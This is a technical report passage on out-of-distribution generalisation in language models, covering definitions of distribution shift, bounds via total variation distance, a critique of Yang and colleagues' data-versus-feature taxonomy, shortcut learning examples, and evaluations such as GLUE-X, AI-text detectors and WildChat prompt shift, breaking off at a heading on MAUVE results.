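# Out-of-distribution generalisation in language models: the division into data-distribution and feature-distribution problems

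## Training and test distributions

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to do well on data that differ statistically from its training data. Language models face this problem whenever people use them on text unlike their training text, for example when a translation system trained on news articles is used on social media comments, or a sentiment classifier trained mostly on film reviews is used on book reviews. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) sort the resulting failures into two kinds: those that come from how the data differ, whatever the model, and those that come from the features a model relies on. Both kinds presuppose a formal definition of "out of distribution" (OOD), which requires some probability theory to state and more to apply.

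### Examples and expected error

A labelled example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input and y is the output that counts as correct for it. In sentiment classification, x is a review and y is "positive" or "negative". In translation, x might be an English sentence and y a French one. For a language model that predicts text, x is the text so far and y is the next word.

A distribution over examples gives a probability to every possible pair of input and output. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, includes this distribution in the definition of a task, along with the sets of possible inputs and admissible outputs. In translation, the distribution gives high probability to pairs of sentences that translate each other. Nobody observes the whole distribution, only a finite sample from it, the training set.

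To judge a classifier, one needs a loss function, which scores each prediction. The simplest gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error under a distribution P is the average loss over all possible examples, each weighted by its probability:

error(P) = Σ P(x, y) ℓ(x, y)

Here ℓ(x, y) is the loss on one pair, and the sum runs over all pairs. With the 0-or-1 loss, the sum is the chance that the classifier gets a random example wrong, and accuracy is one minus that chance. Since nobody can compute the sum, training minimises the average loss over the available examples, called the empirical risk.

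Using the average error over a sample to estimate the average over the distribution relies on the assumption that training and test examples are all drawn independently from the same distribution. Researchers usually arrange for this by shuffling a single collection of texts and holding part of it back for testing. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers on generalisation, describes the progress measured this way. Scores for grammatical analysis on one standard collection of parsed sentences rose from a little over 80% at the end of the 1990s to as much as 96%. Scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. The review also lists many studies in which models with top scores on shuffled data failed on data from elsewhere.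 Both results are possible because a score on held-back data estimates the expected error under the distribution that supplied those data, and the assumption does not justify extending that estimate to any other distribution.

Yang and colleagues define the other case in one line. The training set comes from a distribution P_train, the test set from a distribution P_test, and "out of distribution" refers to the circumstance that

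P_train ≠ P_test.

Both are distributions over pairs, so the inequality covers a change in the texts, a change in the labels, or a change in how the two go together. (A present-day language model has several training distributions, one for each stage of its making; a single one is enough for the definitions.)

### Covariate, concept and full shift

Any distribution over pairs splits into two factors:

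p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), is the probability of each text. The second, p(y|x), is the probability of each label given the text, and it effectively describes the task. Two distributions over pairs can differ in either factor or both, and Hupkes and colleagues classify shifts by which factors differ.

If only p(x) changes, the shift is called a covariate shift ("covariates" is the statistical term for inputs). Michel's example of a translation system that moves from news to social media comments is roughly a covariate shift, because informal sentences become much more common but the correct translation of any given sentence stays the same.

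If only p(y|x) changes, the shift is a concept shift. Hupkes and colleagues illustrate it with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. p(y|x) can also change over time or from place to place. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a negative word that becomes slang for something good, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States.

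The mascara example does not fully isolate a change in p(y|x), because reviews of software and mascara also differ in nearly all their other words, so the distribution of texts changes too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses product reviews rated one to five stars and converts the ratings to "positive" or "negative" by choosing a cut-off. Suppose three stars count as positive in training and negative in the test. The reviews and their frequencies are unchanged, but the correct label of every three-star review has flipped.

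Under concept shift, the same example has contradictory labels in training and test, so it is hard to say what good generalisation would be, as Hupkes and colleagues point out. One remedy they describe is to put the missing information into the input. If x reads "mascara: it doesn't run", its correct label is stable again, and at most a covariate shift remains. Whether a change is a concept shift therefore depends partly on what the experimenter includes in x. The experimenter cannot always include the missing information. In Michel's example from toxicity detection, some slurs are insults from outsiders but ordinary words among the people who have reclaimed them, and a classifier that receives only the text has no access to the speaker's identity.

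Hupkes and colleagues call a change in both factors a full shift. The move from software reviews to mascara reviews, taken as a whole, is a full shift because the vocabulary changes and so does the correct reading of some phrases that appear in both. Many real changes of domain (a domain is a body of text with its own topic, style or source) are probably full shifts too. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but they class a change of domain as covariate shift if the task stays the same. In this literature, "covariate shift" is therefore best read as an assumption about the labels that may not have been checked.

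The term "label shift" has two meanings. Hupkes and colleagues use it for what this report calls concept shift, a change in p(y|x). Michel, like many statisticians, reserves it for a change in p(y), the overall frequency of each label, while the distribution of texts within each label stays the same. The two shifts are different, although the second usually changes p(y|x) too. For example, "not bad" might occur in 20% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, in both training and test data. If half of all reviews are positive, a review with that phrase is positive with probability 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or two thirds. If only one review in five is positive, the probability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.08), or one third, even though the phrase still means the same thing.

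### A worked example

Take a sentiment classifier that gets 95% of film reviews right and 75% of book reviews. Its training distribution consists of 90% film reviews and 10% book reviews. The test distribution has the proportions reversed. Expected accuracy is the average over each mixture:

training: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%

test: 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 75% = 77%

Accuracy falls by 16 points, although the classifier and the correct labels are unchanged and no new kind of text has appeared. Michel lists this pattern as sub-population shift, in which both distributions mix the same components in different proportions. It is also a covariate shift, provided each text keeps its correct label.

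The 93% accuracy therefore depends on the mixture of reviews as well as the classifier. Under covariate shift, one can compute the accuracy on a different mixture in advance, using a standard correction that Michel describes. It weights each example by how much more common its text is in the test distribution than in training. Film reviews are a ninth as common in the test distribution and book reviews nine times as common, so the reweighted error is 0.9 × 5% × 1/9 + 0.1 × 25% × 9 = 23%, which matches the test error. The correction would fail if the training distribution contained no book reviews, because there would be no examples of them to reweight.

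### How large is a shift?

P_train ≠ P_test is a seriously flawed definition because it is nearly always true. Two distributions are equal only if they assign the same probability to every pair, and no two real sources of text do. For example, the reviews that a website receives in May and in June differ in this sense. Michel calls the inequality too broad to be realistic, "let alone useful in practice", and gives the extreme case of a test in which every label is the opposite of the training one, which satisfies the inequality even though no model could do both tasks.

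Statistical tests do not fix the definition, because their results depend more on the amount of data than on whether a difference matters. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, randomly split 820 long written texts from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, into two equal groups. He compared their word frequencies with a chi-square test, which measures how far two sets of counts differ beyond chance. If chance alone were at work, the average discrepancy score per word would have been 0.5. It was 18.76 for the ten most common words and still 1.15 in the rarest class, so by the usual standards the two halves were clearly different, even though they came from the same pool. The test assumes that words occur independently of each other, but a text that mentions a chandelier once is likely to mention it again. The same problem affects corpora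 with different origins, and with enough text a test will find a difference between practically any two of them.

What the inequality lacks is a size. The simplest one to add is the total variation distance, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes informally as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions can give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. An equivalent formula adds up the differences pair by pair and halves the result:

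TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

where z stands for a pair (x, y), P for the training distribution and Q for the test distribution.

This distance puts a ceiling on how much the expected error can change. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1. The change in expected error is

error(Q) − error(P) = Σ ℓ(z) (Q(z) − P(z)).

Both distributions sum to 1, so the differences Q(z) − P(z) sum to 0, and subtracting a constant from the loss leaves the total alone. Subtract one half:

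error(Q) − error(P) = Σ (ℓ(z) − ½) (Q(z) − P(z)).

Now ℓ(z) − ½ lies between −½ and ½, so no term can exceed ½ |Q(z) − P(z)|. Adding up the terms gives

error(Q) − error(P) ≤ TV(P, Q),

and the same argument with P and Q exchanged bounds a fall in error. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) has this proof in a general form, where the distance is multiplied by the range of the loss.

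A small shift cannot reduce average accuracy by much. If the share of book reviews rises from 10% to 12%, the distance is 0.02, and no classifier can lose more than two percentage points of accuracy, though it can still do badly on some rare kind of text without much effect on the average. The harm from a large shift depends on where the classifier makes its mistakes. In the film and book example, the distance is 0.8, because the two distributions differ most in the probability that a review is about a book. Accuracy could therefore fall by up to 80 points, but it actually falls by 16. A classifier that was right on every film review and wrong on every book review would lose the full 80, going from 90% to 10%, while one that was equally accurate on both would lose nothing.

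As a practical tool the bound is poor. Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, trace its simplest form to *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010) by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues and repeat two complaints that Ben-David and colleagues had made themselves. One is pessimism: the bound allows for mistakes located in the worst possible place, which real classifiers seldom manage. The other is that nobody can estimate the distance efficiently from finite samples. With text the difficulty is easy to see. Two samples of long reviews will hardly have one review in common, so a naive count puts the distance close to 1 even if both samples come from the same source. (There is also a trap in the notation. Siry and colleagues use a version of the distance twice as large as the one above, as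 some authors do, and with it the bound is looser by a factor of two.)

Siry and colleagues tighten the bound by separating the texts that both distributions contain from those that only the test distribution contains. For shared texts, the error can grow by no more than the largest factor by which any text is more common in the test distribution than in training. For new texts, the worst case is that the classifier is always wrong. In the film and book example, the test distribution has no new texts, and no text is more than nine times as common in it as in training, so an error of 7% can grow to at most 63%. The plain bound is 87%, and the actual error is 23%.

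Michel also describes a more usable measure, based on how easily a classifier can tell the two collections of text apart. If the classifier's best error rate is ε, the measure is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never errs. Michel cites comparisons in which this measure predicted well how far performance would drop in a new domain. However, its value depends on the family of classifiers used, so it is not a property of the data alone.

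### Three senses of "out of distribution"

Yang and colleagues use the term in three different ways. They define it by an inequality between distributions, then apply it first to single documents and later to models.

In the second use, a document is an "OOD sample" if it comes from a distribution Q "significantly different" from another distribution P. The survey calls P the true target distribution and describes it as close to the training distribution but not identical to it. By the inequality, the move from training to target is already out of distribution, but in this passage only documents from Q count as OOD, and the survey gives no threshold for "significantly". The survey's preprint, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023), has a stricter condition. It assumes that Q has support outside the support of P, where the support of a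 distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Loosely, if the target and training distributions are treated as the same, the document has to be of a kind that the training distribution could not have produced. The published version drops that condition and says only that such a sample "may" have a vocabulary or language that P lacks.

In the worked example, book reviews make up a tenth of the training distribution, so on the strict reading none of them is out of distribution, yet they account for nearly all of the lost accuracy. The strict reading is also awkward for text because even a French sentence has a tiny but nonzero probability of appearing in an English review, as a quotation. The clearest cases of text outside the training distribution are words that did not exist when the data was collected, such as "COVID-19", which appears in no collection of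 texts from 2018. Rarity alone does not prove a shift, since an odd input may come from a thinly populated region of the training distribution, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

The third use applies to models. A classifier "is considered OOD", in the survey's words, if the shift makes it do significantly worse on Q than on P. By this definition, the film and book classifier is out of distribution, but a second classifier that gets 93% right on both kinds of review is not, even though the texts are the same for both classifiers.

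A model therefore does not necessarily fail on examples from a different distribution. *OODBench* (2026) measured how often OOD examples cause vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to hallucinate, meaning that they generate text that disagrees with the image. It uses OOD in the first sense, for examples that come from a distribution other than the training one. About 35% of these examples led to hallucination, and the other 65% caused no failure of that type.

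Yang and colleagues mix the senses again when they turn to detection, the task of flagging OOD inputs automatically. They begin with a probability that a document x is out of distribution, averaged over possible settings θ of the model's parameters:

P(OOD|x) = Σ P(OOD|θ, x) P(θ|x)

Expanding this by Bayes' rule, they gloss one term as the probability of the *model* being OOD and the next as the likelihood of the words given that the *document* is OOD, so the symbol changes its meaning within a line. Then comes the rule that is supposed to put the formula to work. It flags x whenever

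max P(y|x) < ε,

where the maximum runs over the labels y and ε is a chosen threshold. Both versions of the survey call this a threshold on the posterior OOD probability. It is nothing of the kind. The quantity on the left is the classifier's confidence in its favourite label, and P(OOD|x) appears nowhere in it.

Li and colleagues argue that a whole family of detection methods wrongly uses a classifier's confidence to judge whether an input is out of distribution. Confidence measures how sure the classifier is about which of its labels fits, not where the input came from. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label a picture of an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane happens to have the features that separate dogs from cats in the training pictures. The opposite error is also possible, since an ordinary training example can be ambiguous and so receive low confidence. Li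 and colleagues point out that detection requires the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), which equals P(OOD|x) up to a constant.

In the example of film and book reviews, let "OOD" mean that a review comes from the test distribution, and suppose that beforehand this is as likely as not. P(OOD|x) is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, for any book review and 10% for any film review. Suppose the classifier labels a rave review of a novel positive with 99% confidence and a lukewarm film review positive with 55%. With a threshold of 80%, the rule flags the film review and passes the book review, even though the book review is much more likely to be OOD. P(OOD|x) can be calculated here only because the example specifies both distributions. In practice the test distribution is usually unknown, and p(x|OOD) cannot be derived from the training distribution alone.

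## The division into data and features

Yang and colleagues released two versions of their taxonomy in 2023. In the May preprint, they sort problems by source into "Systematic Data Variance", which covers variation in the data, and "Distorted Features", which covers biases that the model acquires while learning. In the version published in December, they shorten these headings to "Data" and "Features". They describe the data distribution as "model-independent" and the feature distribution as "model-oriented". Both versions have the same two-way division, though a few topics moved from one category to the other.

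A feature here is any property of an input that a model can use to make predictions, such as a word, the input's length or its topic. Both versions connect feature-distribution problems with shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but do not make it correct. They connect data-distribution problems with domain generalisation, the problem of doing well in a domain absent from the training data.

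Linyi Yang and colleagues justify the division by pointing to a gap in earlier surveys. They identify *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* by Wang, Wang and Diyi Yang (2021) as the closest to their own, but object that it does not separate variation in the data from shortcut features. This is true of its layout, though not quite of its content. Wang and colleagues sort research by whether experimenters altered the test inputs on purpose or the distribution shifted naturally. They then discuss reliance on spurious features, which are roughly the same as shortcuts, as a common explanation for failures under both kinds of shift.

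The two schemes sort cases differently. Suppose a classifier of film reviews has learned to treat the name of a successful studio as praise. An experimenter can expose this by swapping the studio names in the test reviews, or by collecting new reviews after the studio releases a bad film. Wang and colleagues would class the first test as a synthetic shift and the second as a natural one. Yang and colleagues would class both under features, because the studio's name misleads the classifier in each.

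### The survey's two examples

One figure illustrates both kinds of problem. For the data problem, it contrasts words from technology texts, such as "Metaverse" and "Blockchain", with words from biology texts, such as "COVID-19" and "vaccine". This example doesn't need a particular model, since anyone with the two collections of text could list the words that differ.

The example for feature-distribution problems comes from textual inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither (labelled "neutral"). The premise is that two dogs are running through a field. The entailed hypothesis has five words, the neutral one fourteen and the contradictory one three, so a model could learn to guess the label from the length of the hypothesis while ignoring the premise.

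The published survey misreports a real pattern. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reported the pattern in SNLI, a large inference dataset for which crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (roughly, words) were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were *entailments*, perhaps because workers often made an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise. The survey's preprint reports this correctly, but the published text changes "entailment" to "contradiction", and the figure has the same error, labelling its shortest hypothesis, "Pets are sitting", a "contradiction". A model that had learned SNLI's actual length pattern would probably label that sentence an entailment.

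The figure's sentences are also adapted from the sample that SNLI's crowd workers received with their instructions. In that sample, which Gururangan and colleagues reprint, the neutral hypothesis has eight words and the contradictory one seven, so length barely distinguishes them. The figure adds a boy and a playground to the neutral sentence and removes the couch from the contradictory one.

A bigger gap in the example is that it has no test set. If the test hypotheses also come from SNLI, relying on their length does not hurt a model's performance. It becomes a problem on a dataset such as MedNLI, a clinical counterpart of SNLI, where length does not appear to help distinguish the labels, according to *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021). Two collections of text are enough to list the words that differ between technology and biology, but showing that length misleads a model also requires a model.

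### The studio's name

A hypothetical set of film reviews, half positive and half negative, makes the distinction exact. Each review contains one of two sentiment words, "delightful" or "tedious", and the name of one of two film studios. The sentiment word agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training and test. The studio's name agrees with the label 95% of the time in training, because one studio was making mostly good films and the other mostly bad ones. By the time of the test, this pattern has reversed, and the name agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The word and the name are independent given the label, so knowing which word a positive review contains gives no further information about the studio.

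Model A uses only the word and scores 90% in both training and the test. Model B uses only the name and scores 95% in training but 10% in the test.

B may look like the product of careless training, but no predictor does better on the training distribution. This follows from the odds, the probability that a review is positive divided by the probability that it is negative. By Bayes' rule and the independence of the two features,

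odds(positive | word, name) = odds(positive) × P(word | positive) / P(word | negative) × P(name | positive) / P(name | negative)

The first factor is 1, because the labels are balanced. "Delightful" contributes 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, and the successful studio contributes 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. "Tedious" and the unsuccessful studio contribute 1/9 and 1/19.

When the two features indicate the same label, the odds in favour of that label are 9 × 19, or 171 to 1. When they conflict, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the label that the studio's name indicates, so a review with "delightful" and the unsuccessful studio is more likely negative, and one with "tedious" and the successful studio is more likely positive. The name therefore always indicates the more probable label. The most accurate predictor on the training distribution must follow the name every time, and it will be right 95% of the time. Also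 using the word can improve the predictor's confidence, which should be about 99% when the features agree and 68% when they conflict, but not its accuracy.

The ranking reverses on the test distribution. The name of the formerly successful studio now multiplies the odds by 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9, so together with "delightful" it leaves the odds even, while "delightful" with the other studio gives odds of 81 to 1 in favour of positive. A is right 90% of the time, which is the most any predictor can achieve.

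The two distributions differ only in the share of reviews in which the name agrees with the label, which falls from 95% to 10%, so the total variation distance between them is 0.85. This means that the shift can lower a classifier's accuracy by at most 85 points. B's accuracy falls by this maximum, while A's is unchanged.

As with the mascara reviews, whether this is a covariate shift depends on what x includes. It can be one if x is the full text, from which a human reader could work out the verdict, but not if x is only the word and the name.

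The numbers are artificial, but researchers build real test sets in much the same way. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes PunctuatedSST-2, in which each text from a sentiment dataset gets an exclamation mark or a full stop. The mark matches the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data, 80% in the other and 10% in the test data.

Names can have the same effect without experimenters arranging it. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a simple classifier on sentences from film reviews and looked at the weight it gave each word. "Spielberg" counted strongly towards a positive label, while "seagal", the name of an actor known for martial-arts films, counted more towards a negative label than "failure" did. The classifier might well label a complaint about a bad Spielberg film as positive.

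### One shift, two outcomes

Models A and B are simplifications, since a trained classifier normally uses many features at once. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same comparison with real text. It trains two classifiers, each a single trainable layer on top of the same fixed language model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. The classifiers differ only in their training objective. One minimises the average loss over all training examples, as is usual. The other adds a penalty for relying on features whose connection with the label varies between two parts of the training data.

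In one experiment the classifiers had to predict whether readers had found an Amazon book review helpful. The experimenters inserted "moon" or "sun" before common words such as "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, and never in the test. They also flipped a fifth of the labels, to keep the real content of the reviews from being too easy a guide. The ordinary classifier fell from 81.4% on held-back data with the training pattern to 11.7% in the test. The classifier with the penalty went from 75.8% to 67.2%. The shift was identical for both, and only one collapsed. (The comparison is not perfectly even, because the penalty makes use of the information about which half each example came from.)

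A second experiment closely resembles the studio example. Grunenwald and colleagues added actors' names to film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman to positive ones and Adam Sandler to negative ones. They then tested each review with no added name, with the matching name and with the wrong name.

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No added name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name matches the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
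| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

The ordinary classifier performs better except when the names are misleading. Even then, it classifies more than half of the reviews correctly, so unlike B, it must also be using the rest of the text. The penalty lowers accuracy by about four points on reviews without an added name.

The odds also suggest that a classifier will rely on a shortcut when the legitimate evidence is weaker. Results from the same researchers on short biographies fit this. The task was to distinguish a typically male profession from a typically female one. Gender correlated with profession in training, and the correlation was reversed in the test. In the test, the ordinary classifier averaged 28.3% for the five pairs of professions closest in meaning, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58.4% for the five most distant pairs, such as rapper and nurse. When the professions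 are similar, words about the work separate them less well, which leaves gender as the relatively stronger clue. The pattern has exceptions, and Grunenwald and colleagues say that closeness in meaning does not fully explain it.

The training distribution does not always explain which feature a model uses, though. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies tasks in which a stable feature predicts the label perfectly, so the best predictor does not need a shortcut. Ordinary training still produced models that depended more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. They used the shortcut wherever it worked and in effect memorised the remaining training examples. Training had not stopped too early, since the final loss was about one billionth.

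The paper attributes this to ordinary training, which favours the classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin among those that fit the data. The shortcut in these tasks varies on a larger scale than the stable feature, so relying on it gives a wider margin for the same size of weights. In the studio example, the preference for the name follows from the distribution alone, but here the preference for the shortcut comes from the training method, so "model-oriented" is a good name for this half of the taxonomy.

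### What each half describes

The data half describes a pair of datasets, while the feature half also describes a model. In the studio example, the name's agreement with the label falls from 95% to 10% regardless of the model, but this fall alone does not determine whether anything will go wrong. B fails because it relies on the name, which is not true of A. A shift is therefore model-independent, but the harm it does depends on the model.

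The same model can also do well under a large shift while relying on a shortcut. In a second test, the studio name still agrees with the label 95% of the time, but 40% of the reviews use sentiment words that never occurred in training. A is at chance on those reviews, so its accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. B relies on the name and still scores 95%.

| Data | Model A (word) | Model B (name) |
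|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 95% |
| Test 1: the studios' fortunes reverse | 90% | 10% |
| Test 2: new sentiment words | 74% | 95% |

A's loss in the second test is purely a data-distribution problem. A relies on the right kind of evidence but fails because the training data contained too little of it. Someone who saw only the second test would choose B as the more robust model, but B would perform poorly when the studios' fortunes changed.

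In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked question-answering models in two ways. The models were all trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. One set of rankings used accuracy on five other question-answering datasets, and the other used reliance on five known shortcuts, such as preferring an answer close to words from the question. They measured reliance by comparing each model's accuracy on SQuAD questions that the shortcut solves with its accuracy on those it does not.

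They compared the rankings with a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The order of the models on TriviaQA, an outside dataset, matched their order by average shortcut reliance fairly well, at 0.81. The order on NaturalQuestions, another outside dataset, was almost unrelated to it, at 0.09. The correlation for ordinary held-back questions from SQuAD was 0.70, so testing within the training distribution was much more informative about shortcuts than testing on NaturalQuestions.

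Part of the reason is that the datasets share shortcuts, as one would expect from the two tests in the table. When Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on the outside datasets, most of the models relied on SQuAD's shortcuts at least as much as a model trained on SQuAD did. Where the shortcuts did not apply, the models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost about five times as much accuracy as the SQuAD-trained model. Shared shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, since TriviaQA was also the best of the datasets at revealing shortcuts.

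The feature half also requires a view of what the task is. In the training distribution, the studio's name is just a feature with odds of 19 to 1, next to one with odds of 9 to 1. Identifying it as a shortcut requires either a test distribution in which it stops working or the knowledge that a studio's name is not what makes a review favourable. Wang and Culotta used human judgement. Two annotators counted a word as genuine if, all else being equal, they would expect it to be a determining factor in the label. Their agreement was around 96%, and most of their disagreements concerned slang and abbreviations. This judgement is easy for single words in film reviews. It is harder for a property such as length, which is irrelevant to whether one sentence entails another but may be a good reason to call a review unhelpful.

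### Two senses of "feature distribution"

The survey uses the term "feature distribution" inconsistently. In its introduction, the feature distribution is the "model-oriented" side of the division, in contrast to the data. But in the half on data, Yang and colleagues write that different domains have "intrinsically different feature distributions", meaning that technology and biology texts differ in vocabulary, which is a property of the texts.

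The first sense is common elsewhere. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines covariate shift as a change in "the feature distribution p(x)", so there the features are the inputs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* likewise locates covariate shift in "feature space", but a few lines later it uses the second sense, warning that models under such a shift tend to have learned spurious features. A reader who applies the first sense to the taxonomy of Yang and colleagues will misclassify the technology and biology example.

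From here on, this report calls a difference in vocabulary between domains a difference in the distribution of inputs, p(x), not in the "feature distribution". A *data-distribution problem* is a failure traced to differences between the training and test texts or labels, described without reference to any model. A *feature-distribution problem* is a failure traced to a particular model's reliance on features that predicted the label in training but do not in the test. B's collapse fits both definitions, since it can be traced to the change in the studios' fortunes or to B's reliance on their names.

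## Problems in the data distribution

The survey by Yang and colleagues groups changes of domain, noise such as typing errors and missing words, and new combinations of familiar parts as data problems, though the classification of the last is disputed. Changes in a system's users, time of use and labels also fit this category, because they too are differences between two collections of examples.

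### A new domain

In the strictest kind of domain change, the model has had no examples from the test domain, labelled or unlabelled. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared models with people under this condition. It kept the training data of eight GLUE tasks and added 15 test sets from other sources. For sentiment, a model learned from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and then classified reviews from sites such as Yelp and Amazon. The people received instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then labelled 1,000 texts from each new test set.

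| Average over eight tasks | Original domain | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87.1% | 80.1% |
| ELECTRA-large (best model) | 89.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.4% | 66.9% |

ELECTRA-large, a model from 2020, did slightly better than people in the original domains and clearly worse in the new ones. Almost half of the gap in the new domains came from a single task, judging whether English is acceptable. Without that task, people averaged 83.2% and ELECTRA-large 79.9%. On sentiment, the model scored higher than people, 94.7% to 92.4%.

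Some of these figures are shaky. The human scores on three tasks were still under revision, and the paper's introduction gives the human average as 81.3%, which matches a different set of scores in its appendix. The appendix also prints 69.68% as ELECTRA-large's average in the comparison with GPT-3.5, but the eight scores in that row average 74.68%. GPT-3.5 was therefore almost eight points behind, not three. (It was also at a disadvantage, since it received one example per label in its prompt and no training on the tasks.)

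The gap that GLUE-X measured between people and models is out of date, because much stronger models have appeared since. Testing a current model on GLUE-X would not settle how well it copes with a new domain, since its undisclosed pretraining data may include the test sets. Yang and colleagues already gave this warning about the GPT-3.5 scores.

More recent evidence comes from classifiers with a known training set, such as detectors of AI-written text. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa-large as a detector on MAGE, a collection of 437,000 texts from ten domains, in which 27 language models wrote the machine texts. RoBERTa-large dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, but it roughly matched the specialised detectors in their comparisons. They trained it on nine domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this so that each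 domain was the test domain once. The same language models wrote the machine texts throughout, so only the domain changed.

Because a false accusation is costly, Shen and colleagues measured how many machine texts the detector catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of human ones. On MAGE's ordinary test set it caught 80.1%. On the held-out domains it caught 58.8% on average, ranging from 86.6% on arguments from a Reddit forum to 27.4% on news. (The ordinary test set is a different sample, so the size of the drop is approximate.)

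Even the 58.8% figure overstates the detector's performance. The detector gave 3,019 of 5,000 human texts from the held-out domains a probability of at least 95% of being machine-written, so a 95% threshold chosen in advance would have wrongly flagged most of them. Flagging only 1% requires a threshold above 95%, and finding that threshold requires human texts from the new domain.

A second collection, FAID, separates the effect of a new domain from that of a new generator (the language model that wrote the text). Its training texts are student theses and paper abstracts, each labelled as human, machine or a mixture of both. A smaller RoBERTa scored 93.7% on held-out texts of the same kind, 92.7% on academic texts by unfamiliar generators, and 72.7% on essays from an English-language exam by familiar generators. Further training on a validation set of such essays raised the last score to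 91.5%, so the task was learnable and the model had mostly lacked examples.

A change of domain does not always worsen detection. The detector trained on MAGE caught 89.6% of the machine texts in HC3, an early collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, a higher share than in MAGE's own test set. Text by early ChatGPT may be easier to recognise.

### New times, users and places

The requests that people send to a language model change as they get used to it and as new people arrive. If the correct answer to a given request stays the same, this is a covariate shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies such changes in WildChat, a collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users received free access to OpenAI's models in return for consent to the use of their data. The researchers kept 479,000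 opening prompts that a classifier marked as English, each with the model's first answer.

They divided the prompts in three ways:

- by time, into 12 equal parts that they call months;
- by user group, according to how early a user first appeared and how many prompts the user sent per day, with IP addresses standing in for users;
- by place, using nine cities, states and regions, among them California, Moscow and Tokyo.

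They paired training and test sets from different parts to make 192 settings: 64 across time, 56 across user groups and 72 across places. Many settings shared a training set, so there were only 27 training sets. They fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each training set, producing 81 models.

#### How MAUVE works

Seegmiller and Preum measured the shifts mainly with MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*MAUVE*, 2021) designed to compare machine-written text with human text. Two samples of long texts have hardly any text in common, which makes them difficult to compare directly, as with total variation distance. MAUVE therefore compares groups of similar texts.

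A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then sorts the texts from both samples into groups. The share of each sample in each group gives two simple distributions, P and Q.

The next step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution R stands in for P:

KL(P|R) = Σ P(j) log (P(j) / R(j))

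where j runs over the groups. This is 0 if P and R are equal, but infinite if P contains a group that R lacks. To avoid infinite values, MAUVE compares both distributions with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Each value of λ gives one point on a curve:

(exp(−c KL(Q|R)), exp(−c KL(P|R)))

Here c is a positive constant that the user chooses. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve, and it reaches 1 only if P and Q are identical.

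If the film and book reviews are split 90 to 10 in one sample and 10 to 90 in the other, the mixture at λ = ½ is half film and half book. Both divergences are then 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37, and with c = 1 the point is (0.69, 0.69). For identical samples it would be (1, 1).

A MAUVE score can't be interpreted on its own, because it depends on c. If the samples have no group in common, the two coordinates are (1 − λ)^c and λ^c, and the area is ½ when c = 1 but 1/252 when c = 5. The score should therefore be compared with a baseline computed by the same procedure. For random splits of the WildChat prompts, Seegmiller and Preum got an average score of 0.96.

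#### What the 73% loss means

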